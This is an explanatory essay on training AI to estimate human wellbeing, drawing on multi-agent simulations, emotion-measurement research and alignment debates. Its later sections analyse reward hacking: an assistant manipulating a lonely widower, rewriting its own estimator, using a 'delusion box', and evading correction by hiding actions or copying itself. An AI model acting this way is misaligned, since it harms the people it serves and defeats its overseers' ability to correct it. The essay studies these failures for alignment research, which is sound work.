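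In Clean Up, five agents eat apples, which stop growing when waste fills a river. Cleaning the river earns no reward. The table gives the average number of apples eaten in each round of 1,000 steps.

| Type of concern | Others' rewards | All five agents | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not used | 248 | 5 |
| Benevolence, added to reward | True | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolence, added to reward | Estimated | 1,512 | 0 |
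| Benevolence, used to assign credit | Estimated | 1,286 | 83 |
| Inequity aversion, added to reward | True | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion with look-ahead, added to reward | Estimated | 1,353 | 252 |

Benevolence made the group far better off, but it left one agent with nothing. In the group with access to true rewards, the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned. We should expect this from agents that care about an average, which doesn't depend on who eats the apples. The cleaners had a reason to keep cleaning because they were benevolent too, and so were rewarded when others ate apples.

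The agents in the last row shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. They also had a look-ahead, meaning they estimated the others' future rewards as well as their recent ones. Without it, an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to eat, so agents that dislike being ahead stop eating.

Mohamed and colleagues emphasise that these agents did better than inequity-averse agents with access to true rewards. But the inequity-averse agents had no look-ahead, which roughly doubled the output of the agents that used estimates. Look-ahead may therefore explain the whole advantage, since it would be odd if estimating others' rewards were better in itself than knowing them.

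Commons Harvest requires restraint, because apples grow back only near other apples. Seven selfish agents ate 211 apples in total, and the poorest got 28. Benevolent agents that used estimates to assign credit left apples so that more could grow, and ate 416, but their poorest agent got only about 8. With true rewards, benevolent agents ate 657, but one agent took about 560 of them. Benevolence nearly doubled the harvest with estimates and tripled it with true rewards, but in both cases the poorest agent ate less than the poorest selfish agent.

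Agents in this game can also fire a beam that takes 50 points from whoever it hits. Inequity-averse agents with access to true rewards ended with a total of −1,935, which they could reach only by shooting one another. An agent that dislikes being behind can narrow the gap by shooting whoever is ahead, and it can identify that agent accurately when it knows others' true rewards.

### Seeing less of the map

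In those experiments, every agent could see the whole map. When Mohamed and colleagues restricted each agent's view to a window of 15 by 15 squares around itself, the inequity-averse agents that had shared evenly in Clean Up ate nothing unless they also had a memory.

Their estimates of the others' rewards still had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true values. The problem came from the look-ahead. To estimate another agent's prospects, an agent applies its own predictions of future reward to what the other agent can see, which is now a small and possibly unfamiliar part of the map. The first agent may then wrongly conclude that it is far ahead and stop eating. When Mohamed and colleagues removed the look-ahead, the agents ate 111 apples. Agents with access to the true rewards ate 573 apples without the look-ahead and none with it.

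A welfare estimate can thus be nearly perfect about the present and still badly wrong about how someone's life is going. Benevolent agents that used the estimates only to assign credit did much better, eating about 1,280 apples, as many as with the full view.

Even with the smaller window, these agents have more information than an animal would. During training, agent *i* receives agent *j*'s own observations and only has to infer *j*'s reward, whereas a rat watching its neighbour has to infer both the neighbour's observations and its reward.

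### Agents that like apples twice as much

An agent that uses a model of its own reward to infer the rewards of others should get them wrong when the others have different tastes. To test this, Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth 2 instead of 1 to two of the five agents in Clean Up. The other three would then underestimate by half what those two gained from an apple.

This did surprisingly little harm. Agents that relied on their own reward models still shared more evenly than agents given the true rewards. Among inequity-averse agents, for example, the poorest ended with 224 points when they used their own models and 117 when they used the true rewards.

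However, the agents with true rewards didn't use the difference in tastes either. In every group, the two apple lovers ate about as many apples as the others, and so ended up with about twice as many points. As Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge, the test therefore can't show whether judging others by oneself would mislead an agent that would otherwise take their tastes into account. The test was also mild, since every agent still liked apples. A harder test would make apples poisonous to some agents, so that an agent that cared about them but judged them by itself would be rewarded for seeing them eat.

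### Predicting a partner and caring about it

Another simulation from 2026 separates prediction from concern in a game where each agent can take advantage of the other. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, use active inference, a framework in which agents choose actions that they expect to bring about preferred outcomes and to reduce their uncertainty. An agent scores each action by

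**(1 − *λ*) × own expected outcome + *λ* × partner's expected outcome**

where *λ* (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. In the terms of the earlier formula, *w* is *λ* / (1 − *λ*), so a *λ* of 0.5 means that the agent cares equally about both.

Two agents play the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

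If the partner is going to cooperate, cooperating scores 3 whatever *λ* is, while defecting scores 5 × (1 − *λ*), so cooperating scores higher when *λ* is above 0.4. The simulation results fit this threshold fairly well. When both agents had the same *λ*, they cooperated with each other in about half of the rounds at 0.4 and in over 80% at 0.5.

Some agents could also learn about their partner from its past moves, including how much it seemed to care about them. When *λ* was zero, this ability made no difference, and two such agents never cooperated. When *λ* was 0.6, such pairs cooperated in 95% of rounds.

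Against a partner with a *λ* of zero, though, an agent with a *λ* of 0.6 kept cooperating while the partner defected. It earned almost nothing, 4.99 points per round less than its partner. In a separate test against a partner that always defected, the caring agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but still cooperated.

The scoring rule explains why. If the partner is going to defect, cooperating gives the partner 5 and the agent nothing, which scores 5 × *λ*, or 3 when *λ* is 0.6. Defecting gives each of them 1 and scores only 1. The agent should therefore let itself be exploited whenever *λ* is above 0.2. This threshold is lower than the one for cooperating with a cooperator, because the agent's cooperation gains a defector 4 points and loses the agent only 1.

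Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting *λ* depend on how much the partner seems to care, but they have not yet tried this. This change would serve part of the function of Byrnes's friend-or-enemy signal, which can reduce concern for someone or turn it into hostility.

Cooperation can come from foresight as well as concern. Against a partner that copied the agent's previous move, an agent with the same level of concern (*λ* = 0.3) cooperated 47% of the time when it looked one move ahead and 95% when it looked two moves ahead, because looking further ahead let it see that the partner would reciprocate. So the finding that knowledge without coupling produces no help applies to situations like Yoshida and Man's, where the partner can't give anything back.

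### What the designers supplied

In all these simulations, researchers decided that one agent's state should affect another's reward and by how much. Yoshida and Man set *w* to 0.5, and Mohamed and colleagues tried many weights and kept those that worked best in trial runs. The simulations show that this coupling can lead one agent to help another, but no agent had to develop the coupling on its own.

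The designers also solved the grounding problem in advance. Yoshida and Man's program labels one list of five numbers as the possessor's expression and another as the partner's, and sends each to the right place. A brain has no such labels, so Byrnes's proposal relies instead on a reflex that draws attention to other people and a gate that opens at the same time. A simulation of his proposal would have to start with one unlabelled world model and let the agent discover which patterns in it concern somebody else.

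The agents were also very similar, and none of them could fake an expression or tamper with its own estimates. Yoshida and Man's decoder works because both agents express hunger through the same network. If the partner had a different random network, a decoder trained on the possessor's expressions might do no better than an untrained one, and further training on the possessor's own body would not help. The possessor would need other information about what the partner's expressions mean.

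## What an AI's estimate of human wellbeing could be trained on

An animal can apply what it learns from its own pain to a neighbour with a similar body. Nobody has established that AI systems have feelings like ours, so we can't assume an AI could learn from its own feelings what pain or comfort looks like in a person.

It could still learn from labels that people supply, much as patients who have never felt pain learn from others that burns and fractures hurt. A label here is a number that stands for how someone is doing, and the AI would learn to predict it by reducing the squared error, as Yoshida and Man's decoder did. The estimate with the smallest error is

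**welfare estimate = average label among people who look the same to the AI**

An AI trained to predict wellbeing labels also learns any consistent error in them. Suppose ten people send an AI similar messages, and the labels are their own reports of how they are doing. Five are doing well, at 8 out of 10, and five are doing badly, at 2, but three of the unhappy ones politely report an 8. The true average is 5, and the average label is 6.8. Training on a million more messages like these would bring the AI's estimate closer to 6.8 rather than to 5.

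Language models are trained on many descriptions of feelings, which helps them predict how people will say they feel. Someone still has to decide whether to use those self-reports or some other measurement as the correct answer when training a model to estimate wellbeing.

### Faces

Facial expressions could supply labels, since cameras are cheap and don't interrupt anyone. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews how well they indicate anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It cites a meta-analysis that pooled 47 studies covering 3,599 people. On average, people made the expected face in 19% of emotional episodes, with a range of 15% to 25% for individual emotions. The intensity of the expression had an average correlation of 0.32 with measures of the emotion.

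People also make these faces without feeling the emotion. In a press release from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2019), Barrett says that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when they are concentrating. Most studies don't report how often people scowl when they aren't angry. Suppose that they do in 5% of those moments, and that they are angry in 100 moments out of 1,000. A camera would record 25 scowls from angry people and 45 from people who weren't angry. About 36% of the scowls would indicate anger, and 75 of the 100 angry moments would have no scowl.

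People who win a judo match often don't show the smile that psychologists associate with real happiness, in which the cheeks rise and the skin around the eyes wrinkles. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies in which 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 winners smiled this way. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the winners' own reports of how happy they were.

*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) later put the average co-occurrence of emotions and their predicted expressions at 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial ones were counted. The correlation between the intensity of the emotion and the expression was 0.30. The paper concluded that the six emotions do not reliably produce the predicted faces. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), pointed out that the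 association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology.

A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that feelings and facial expressions are linked. But it leaves 91% of the variation in one unexplained by the other, so facial expressions are a poor basis for judging how an individual feels.

Faces may be more useful for judging how something affects a crowd. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 recordings of people watching short videos of events such as births, accidents and practical jokes, and tried to predict the average feelings each video produced. Predictions from one viewer's face had a correlation of only 0.26 with the average feelings reported in the United States, and 0.14 in Japan. Predictions from the average of many faces reached 0.70 and 0.80. The researchers told viewers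 to use their faces expressively, so people who don't know they are being watched might be harder to read.

An AI could learn from averages like these which of two replies tends to cheer people up, but it would learn little about the particular person it was talking to.

The choice of training pictures also matters. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) points out that researchers have traditionally used posed faces. People who pose an emotion produce the expected face more reliably than people who feel it, so an AI trained on posed pictures would mostly learn what people think emotions look like. These beliefs also vary between cultures. The Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea interpret the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners associate with fear as a threat.

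### Sensors on the body

A wristband might detect feelings that people keep off their faces, but it may not reliably show which emotion someone feels. Barrett and colleagues conclude that no measurement of the body or brain, alone or combined with others, can reliably distinguish one emotion from another. In anger, for instance, blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same. Individual experiments find patterns that distinguish emotions, but the patterns differ between experiments even when researchers use the same methods.

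A welfare estimate might only need to distinguish good feelings from bad ones, without identifying the specific emotion. According to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, heart rate, the startle reflex and facial muscle activity depend on how pleasant a feeling is, whereas skin conductance and pupil width depend more on arousal. Someone's palms may therefore sweat from delight or dread, so an AI rewarded for keeping skin conductance low might try to calm people who are happily excited.

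This research is also circular, because researchers have to know when someone is angry before they can find out what anger does to the face or the pulse. Barrett and colleagues note that researchers rely on participants' reports, observers' judgement, or common sense about what a situation should make people feel. Measuring faces and heart rates might let an AI avoid asking people how they are, but research of this kind can't show that these measurements are more accurate than asking.

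### What people say about their lives

Governments have a lot of experience asking people about their wellbeing. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries, which are mostly wealthy, were collecting data on life satisfaction in national surveys. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) distinguishes between how people feel at a particular time, how they evaluate their lives, and whether they feel that what they do is worthwhile.

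Questions about feelings are most accurate when they cover a short period, such as the last 24 hours. Kudrna, Nanomi Arachchige and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the OECD and found strong validity for questions about loneliness, pain, meaning and joy. They also recommend short diaries in which people go back over their day. But any one day may be unusual, so surveys that ask about yesterday need large samples (OECD, 2025). An AI that looks after one person has no such sample, so it would have to ask that person on many different days.

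An evaluation of a whole life depends less on the day someone is asked, though it still contains some random error. *An Existential-Humanistic View of Personality Change* cites an average reliability of 0.72 for single questions about life satisfaction, where 1 would mean no random error. Even if such a question measured exactly the right thing, its answers could have a correlation of at most √0.72, or about 0.85, with the truth. In *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population*, scores on a five-question scale had a correlation of 0.66 with the same people's scores six years later, and the correlations for single questions were lower. Some of the change in scores presumably reflects real changes in satisfaction.

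An AI can't easily replace these questions with facts about someone's circumstances. The same paper cites a survey in which people's satisfaction with their finances correlated at only 0.36 with their actual finances.

Researchers have no true value of life satisfaction to compare the answers with, so they check whether the answers predict what people do. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* found that the lower the number people gave, the more likely they were to take a "get-me-out-of-here" action, such as leaving a job. This held in several areas of life and several countries.

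Answers of this kind may still be less suitable as a reward than as a statistic. In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that such answers only rank people, because nobody knows whether the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 7 to 8. The OECD cites several rebuttals and concludes that the data are meaningful for policy. But an AI that maximises the total score would treat all steps as equal, so it would value raising two contented people from 7 to 8 as much as raising one miserable person from 2 to 4. The finding that low scores predict resignations doesn't show that these gains are equally valuable.

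Ratings of a conversation are much easier to collect than diaries, and developers already train chatbots on them. However, a thumbs-up rates the reply, not the person's wellbeing. As Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues point out in *Positive Alignment* (2026), people may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to understanding. The rater may also be a paid annotator who compares two replies and doesn't know how the person who asked the question is doing. So the evidence that life satisfaction predicts behaviour doesn't support using these ratings to measure wellbeing.

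### A student who wants no help

These labels also measure different things. Laukkonen and colleagues sort philosophers' theories of wellbeing into four families. In the first, a good life consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering. In the second, it consists of getting what one wants, or perhaps only what one would want if well informed. The third lists things that are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, such as friendship and knowledge. The fourth emphasises virtue and the exercise of human abilities.

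Reports of momentary feelings fit the first of these theories, and choices and ratings fit the second. People judging their lives as a whole can take all of these things into account, but they may also misremember or make excuses.

Suppose a student has been stuck on a mathematical proof for forty minutes. She is scowling, her palms are sweating, and she has told her AI tutor not to help. The tutor can learn little from its camera and her wristband, since she might show the same signs whether she was absorbed or close to tears. It can stay silent or show her the solution. These invented scores out of 10 show how the two options might compare under three kinds of label.

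| Label | Tutor shows the solution | Tutor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Her mood ten minutes later | 7 | 3 |
| Whether she got what she asked for | 2 | 9 |
| Her own verdict at the end of the year | 5 | 8 if she solves it, 3 if she gives up |

If a tutoring AI's estimate of a student's wellbeing were trained on her mood, it would be rewarded for interrupting her with the solution, and a higher coupling weight *w* would increase that reward. Suppose showing her the solution raises the estimate by 4 units, and the designers subtract 3 units of reward for ignoring her instruction not to interrupt. If *w* is 0.5, interrupting gains the tutor 0.5 × 4 = 2 units, which is less than the penalty, so it stays silent. If *w* is 1, interrupting gains 4 units, so it overrides her. A higher weight can therefore do more harm when the estimate of wellbeing is wrong.

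A tutor trained on whether she gets what she asks for would leave her alone, even if she had no chance of finding the proof and was about to drop the course. A tutor trained to predict her later verdict should stay silent only if it estimates that she has more than a 40% chance of finding the proof, because 8 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.6 = 5. This is perhaps the most sensible of the three, but it lets the tutor overrule her based on its own forecast.

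The later verdict is also the hardest label to obtain, because one proof will hardly change how she judges her year, let alone her life. If leaving students alone raised their life satisfaction by a hundredth of a standard deviation, researchers comparing two groups would need about 157,000 students in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Making flourishing a training target

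*Positive Alignment*, a paper by Laukkonen and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Oxford and several other universities, appeared in May 2026. It argues that most work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human aims, has focused on preventing harm. A system can pass every safety test and still flatter its users or make them dependent on it. The paper therefore calls on developers to train AI to support human flourishing as well as to avoid harm.

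They suggest training data that follow people over long periods, and reward models that represent conflicts between values, such as honesty and comfort, instead of reducing flourishing to one number. The earlier formula would then need several welfare estimates, each with its own weight. The tutor would still have to choose between speaking and staying silent, so someone would have to set those weights or decide how the AI should learn them.

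Laukkonen and colleagues criticize existing tests of whether AI supports flourishing because most consist of single questions and answers. They would rather follow users over time to see whether users become more capable or more dependent. Because that is slow, they also propose early signs, such as whether people feel more autonomous, competent and connected to others, and whether the AI helps someone finish a task while teaching them to do it alone. The student, for example, might be tested on a similar proof next week without the tutor. Her result seems a better label than her mood after ten minutes, though researchers would still have to show that such signs predict how people are doing years later.

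One objection is that this is paternalism. Laukkonen and colleagues answer that users should choose the goals themselves. If the student told the tutor in September never to let her struggle for more than half an hour, the tutor can remind her of that now and so help her follow her own plan. This is a good answer for people who have made such a plan. But if she has only ever said that she wants no help, the tutor has no permission to act on its own view of her long-term interests. *Positive Alignment* leaves open when an AI may resist someone's stated wishes.

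People also disagree about what a good life is. The student may value working things out for herself, while her parents think she has a duty to pass and support the family. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest starting from values that recur in many cultures, such as safety, relationships and the ability to make choices, and letting communities adapt AI systems to their own traditions. They admit that not everyone accepts even these values, and that building an AI involves taking sides. Letting communities decide also doesn't settle what the tutor should do when the student disagrees with her community.

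The Collective Intelligence Project, working with Anthropic, asked about a thousand members of the public to help write principles for a language model. The model trained on those principles was less biased in several respects and did equally well on standard tests. Developers can therefore use public input in training, but these results don't establish that the model's users were better off.

### When the people who supply the labels leave

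People can't label everything an AI does. Children face a similar problem, since their parents praise and scold them but are not always there. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulated how a learner might keep its caregiver's values after the caregiver has gone, in *Value Internalization*.

The learner moves around a grid of 25 squares with a few obstacles. Each step forward reduces its reward by 0.045 units, and a caregiver gives it 0.4 units whenever it reaches a green square. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver leaves. An ordinary learner soon stops going to the green square, because each step still reduces its reward and reaching the square no longer adds any.

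Another learner has an additional neural network that learns to predict the caregiver's reward from the situation and the action taken. When the caregiver leaves, the network's prediction takes the place of the missing reward:

**total reward = reward from the environment + caregiver's reward if present, or predicted reward if absent**

After its caregiver left, this learner kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. In another test, it met only one obstacle at a time while the caregiver was present, but later taught itself to get past five, doing about as well as a learner that still received the caregiver's rewards. But when a shorter time with the caregiver gave the network only a twelfth of the usual data, the learner went round in circles, which the network wrongly rated as good.

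The learned values last because the network trains only on rewards from when the caregiver was present, so the caregiver's absence never counts as a reward of zero. In Byrnes's theory, the predictor of feelings is protected similarly, because it stops learning whenever attention leaves the body. Here the designers programmed in the distinction between the caregiver's presence and absence.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also taught a learner to help. A boulder blocked another player's way to the green square, and the caregiver rewarded the learner when that player reached it. Learners with the additional network kept moving boulders in new grids after the caregiver left, while those without it stopped.

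Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare the caregiver to the annotators whose ratings train a language model's reward model. In both cases, a learned model can keep supplying rewards when nobody is there to give them, but it can only reproduce what the caregiver or the annotators rewarded. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that if the caregiver had rewarded the learner for moving the boulder, the learner would have taken moving boulders to be the goal.

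The helpful learner also never estimates how well the other player is doing. It has learned that a reward follows when the other player reaches the green square, so it would keep clearing the way there even if the other player came to dislike the square.

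## How a rewarded estimate of wellbeing can be raised without helping anyone

People usually smile because they are happy, so software that estimates their moods from camera images of their faces does better than chance. If an AI is rewarded whenever the estimate rises, it has a reason to produce smiles by any available means, including some that make nobody happier. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about how serious this problem is and how to prevent it.

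### Hibbard's machines and the tiny smiling faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard considered how to keep people safe from machines far more intelligent than they are. He thought that rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics would always be ambiguous, and worried that a super-intelligent machine could look for loopholes in them as a lawyer would. He proposed that machines should instead want people to be happy. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their innate reward. Hibbard considered it very dangerous to give these machines any interests of their own, so in the earlier formula the term for their own reward would be zero, leaving only the welfare estimate.

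Hibbard foresaw that a machine rewarded for average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, and suggested that it should value each person as a mother values each of her children. Hibbard also foresaw that a machine rewarded for being with people might force its company on them, and suggested rewarding it when people want its company. That rules out force, but it also rewards the machine for making people dependent on it.

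Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objected that a drug or vast numbers of tiny mannequins could produce the same faces and voices. In a mailing-list message, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) answered that an intelligent machine would predict the long-term effects of its actions. It would learn that happiness goes with a loving family, freedom and meaningful work, and that unhappiness goes with loneliness and drug addiction. A baby at first loves its mother for simple things such as warmth, milk and smiles, and later connects these to a rich model of her. Hibbard wrote that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice but had never wanted to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

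Most husbands could say the same, but perhaps only because they have innate machinery that Hibbard's machine would lack. In Byrnes's theory, for instance, a person is rewarded by believing that someone they care about is happy, whereas Hibbard's machine would be rewarded by the recogniser's output. A good enough recording of a happy wife would trigger the recogniser just as well as the wife herself.

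Yudkowsky later asked whether a machine like Hibbard's might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face. Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* similarly argues that such scenarios require an AI so incoherent that we can dismiss them as extremely implausible. Loosemore expects that such an AI would notice the incoherence and modify itself, probably becoming safer.

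Yudkowsky (2008) replied in *Magical Categories* that telling two pictures apart is easy, but deciding whether both belong in a category is a different task. He retells a story, possibly a legend, about researchers who trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs of forests. It correctly classified all 100 photographs they had kept aside, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Similarly, a recogniser trained on smiles, frowns, cats and boats has no molecular smiley faces among its examples, so the examples fit a category of smiles that includes such faces just as well as one that excludes them.

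Hibbard was surely right that a capable machine could tell the two apart, and it would probably also know that its designers would be horrified. But its reward depends on the recogniser's output, whatever its designers meant. Yudkowsky added that even a perfect recogniser of human smiles would not be enough, because a powerful machine could fix people's faces in a permanent smile. The machine would seem to work well as long as it could make people smile only by pleasing them.

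By 2008, Hibbard wanted machines to value people's long-term life satisfaction, which a picture of a face can't have. Hibbard (2012) concedes a different error in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, acknowledging that such a machine would maximise its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy.

### Four ways to raise an estimate

An AI can raise its estimate of someone's wellbeing by helping them. It can also raise the estimate without helping them, by altering the estimator's input (such as a face, a questionnaire or a camera image), altering the estimator itself, or altering the person so that they are satisfied with less.

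Suppose an AI assistant looks after a widower who misses his old friends. It estimates his wellbeing from his face and voice on a scale from 0 to 10, and its reward is any rise in the estimate. He starts at 4. These invented figures show how four actions would change the estimate and his true wellbeing, which is judged by what he wants now.

| Action | True change | Change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
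| Arrange visits from his friends | +3 | +2 |
| Get him to smile for the camera | 0 | +4 |
| Persuade him over several months that he needs no company but the assistant's | −2 | +5 |
| Rewrite the estimator so that it always reads 10 | 0 | +6 |

If the assistant can only send messages to his friends, it earns the most reward by arranging visits, and anyone testing it would conclude that it cares about him. Once it can also talk him into posing for the camera, that earns more. When it has learned enough about him to change what he wants, it switches to persuasion, and when it gains access to its own software, it rewrites the estimator. Its reward rises with each new option, from 2 to 4, 5 and then 6, while the true benefit to him goes from 3 to 0, −2 and 0.

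A higher coupling weight *w* would not help, because any positive *w* ranks the four actions in the same order if they all take the same effort.

The figure of −2 is disputable. If wellbeing is just contentment, the widower may be better off after the persuasion. People also change each other for the better, as when a friend gives someone a taste for music, so designers are unlikely to want to forbid every action that alters what satisfies a person. They need a way to tell good changes from bad ones, which the estimate alone doesn't provide.

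### Freezing the estimator or adjusting it

In 2022, Yann LeCun proposed an AI whose behaviour would depend on an "intrinsic cost", a hard-wired module that computes the agent's discomfort. Discomfort might fall when a robot stands up, meets something new, or perceives joy in people nearby. LeCun wanted the module to be immune to learning and outside modification, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour.

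That would stop the assistant from rewriting its estimator, but it could still alter the display or the person. LeCun said little about how to build the module, so Byrnes, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, guessed at the details. In Byrnes's version, annotators rate frames of video from 1 to 10 for whether people nearby are joyful, in pain or praising the AI. Engineers train a neural network on the ratings and then freeze it. People strapped to beds on heroin drips, thanking the AI for keeping the drugs flowing, might get nearly perfect scores. The AI might also discover that films of happy people raise the score, and that certain odd textures in the picture raise it even more.

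The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton would rather keep adjusting the reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they expect AI to learn mainly from the results of its own actions, and they call rewards based on such results grounded. An expert who rates a cake recipe before anyone bakes it can only guess how the cake will turn out, whereas someone who has eaten the cake can report whether it was tasty. An assistant asked to improve a user's fitness might get its reward from their heart rate, sleep and steps, and one that teaches Spanish might get it from exam results.

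The user's feedback, such as how satisfied they are, would then change which signals count and by how much. The AI would learn at two levels, one that pursues the current reward and one that uses feedback to improve it. Silver and Sutton hope that a little human feedback could guide a lot of learning this way, and correct a badly chosen reward before it does much harm.

### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn from experience, but expects this plan to produce something like a human sociopath. An AI rewarded through these signals could raise a user's step count by taking their tracker and attaching it to a paint shaker, lengthen their sleep by drugging them, or improve their heart rate by forcing them to exercise. It could improve their Spanish exam results by bribing or threatening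 the examiner.

An agent can also manipulate the feedback that is meant to correct it. On a podcast, Silver discussed the thought experiment of an AI that turns the whole world into paperclips. Silver suggested that an AI whose overall goal was human wellbeing would notice people's distress as the paperclips piled up, and change course. Byrnes replies that the AI could also force or modify people to show fewer signs of distress.

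Byrnes thinks the second level of learning does not remove the problem. In his example, a user's presses of two buttons, "good" and "bad", set the weights on 100 different signals. If every possible set of weights would lead a powerful AI to do something terrible, a better way of choosing among them would not help.

Developers can switch an AI off, change its reward and try again. For example, if an AI playing a boat-racing game goes round in circles to collect points, they could add a reward for passing waypoints along the course. Byrnes thinks this will keep working until an AI is good enough at planning to foresee the correction. If the correction would stop the AI from achieving its goal, a good plan will include a way to avoid it, such as hiding what it is doing or copying itself somewhere else.

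Finally, nothing else in the design would make the AI kind. Byrnes gives the example of seeing Ahmed in a queue and learning that people who queue there get ice cream. The observer learns how to get ice cream, but gains no reason to want Ahmed to have any. Most people have innate drives that give them such a reason. Byrnes thinks language models get something similar by imitating human text, so a chatbot's friendliness is some evidence, with caveats, of good behaviour. An AI that learned mainly from experience would have neither the innate drives nor the effects of imitation.

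The claim that every set of weights is dangerous is the hardest part to accept, because Byrnes supports it with examples, not a proof. It also applies only to an AI that pursues long-term goals and is powerful enough to carry out such plans. Byrnes agrees that limiting the reward to the next hour might help, but this would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

### Is continual correction enough?

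There is still a good case for correction. Silver and Sutton point out that people set imperfect goals for one another and change them when they see someone gaming the system. They only need to notice trouble and respond while the harm is still small. The widower, for instance, would soon get tired of posing for the camera and complain. If the developers then gave posed smiles no weight, the agent would again earn more reward by arranging visits than by getting him to pose.

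New abilities also tend to develop gradually, so an AI's first attempts at a trick will often be clumsy enough for people to spot. Silver and Sutton add that learning from the physical world takes time, as in a drug trial, which may give people longer to react. One reader of Byrnes's essay leaned towards thinking that developers will have to solve reward hacking (getting reward in ways the designers did not intend) before they can build extremely capable systems.

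Byrnes accepts that correction works today and will for some time. Silver and Sutton say that it can't guarantee perfect alignment, and Silver said on the podcast that an enormous amount of research remains. They disagree mainly about whether correction would still work on an AI that could outwit the people correcting it. Byrnes fears that developers would respond to early warning signs by training them away, and then conclude that they had solved the problem.

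Correction also depends on what people notice and object to. A widower who has come to believe that he needs no friends sees nothing to complain about, and might rate the assistant more highly than before. His feedback would then reinforce whatever led the assistant to persuade him. We therefore expect correction to work well when the harm is visible and reversible and the AI can't influence its judges. A chatbot can hardly avoid influencing the people who rate it, because it talks to them.

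### Judging the future by today's standards

One partial defence changes how the AI evaluates its plans. According to Hibbard's summary, Daniel Dewey argued in 2011 that reinforcement learners will alter their surroundings to get reward, whether or not this achieves what their designers wanted. Dewey discussed giving agents other kinds of utility functions, which are rules that assign a number to each possible outcome. An agent can then predict the future each plan would lead to and score it with its current utility function, even if the plan would change that function.

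People can judge their future selves by what they value today, as in Byrnes's example of an addictive drug. Many people refuse to try such a drug because they don't want to become addicted, although they would find it very rewarding once they had taken it. In the same way, the assistant would predict that if it rewrote its estimator, the widower would be just as lonely as before. Its current estimator rates that future no better than the present, so the assistant has no reason to make the change.

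*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proves that, under some common assumptions, an agent will not modify its utility function when given the chance. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests there may be exceptions, since an AI might change its own goals to cooperate or bargain better with others.

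Hibbard also dealt with a way of altering the display that Ring and Orseau had imagined, a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace what it observes with anything it likes, including observations that bring the maximum reward. Suppose that a reinforcement learner expects an average reward of 1 if it uses the box and 0.8 if it ignores it. Even if it assumes that, when no box exists, searching would earn nothing and not searching would earn 1, it should search once it is more than about 83% sure that the box exists.

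Hibbard's solution was to calculate utility from the agent's model of the world rather than from its observations. When his dogs were out of sight, he believed they were resting in the kitchen and was content, because he cared about the dogs rather than about seeing them. Watching a film would change what he saw but not what he believed about the dogs.

In Hibbard's simplest example, an agent scores a point whenever it correctly names the state of a hidden variable, which it can infer from variables it observes. At each step there is a 1% chance of an unpredictable change. An agent that used the delusion box would miss these changes and have to guess, so it leaves the box alone. In a perfectly predictable world, the agent wouldn't need to keep observing and would no longer have this reason to avoid the box. Hibbard offers the examples as demonstrations and doesn't claim that they cover every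 agent.

The widower's assistant could score its plans in several ways. The figures are again invented.

| What the assistant uses to score a plan | Visits | Posed smiles | Persuasion | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the estimator will read afterwards | +2 | +4 | +5 | +6 |
| Today's estimator, applied to the predicted picture of his face | +2 | +4 | +5 | 0 |
| Today's estimator, applied to his predicted state of mind | +3 | 0 | +5 | 0 |
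| His values today, applied to the predicted future | +3 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Keeping today's estimator removes the assistant's reason to rewrite it, but not its reason to make the widower pose. Applying the estimator to his state of mind removes that reason too. The assistant still gains by persuading him, because the persuasion really will make him content in the predicted future.

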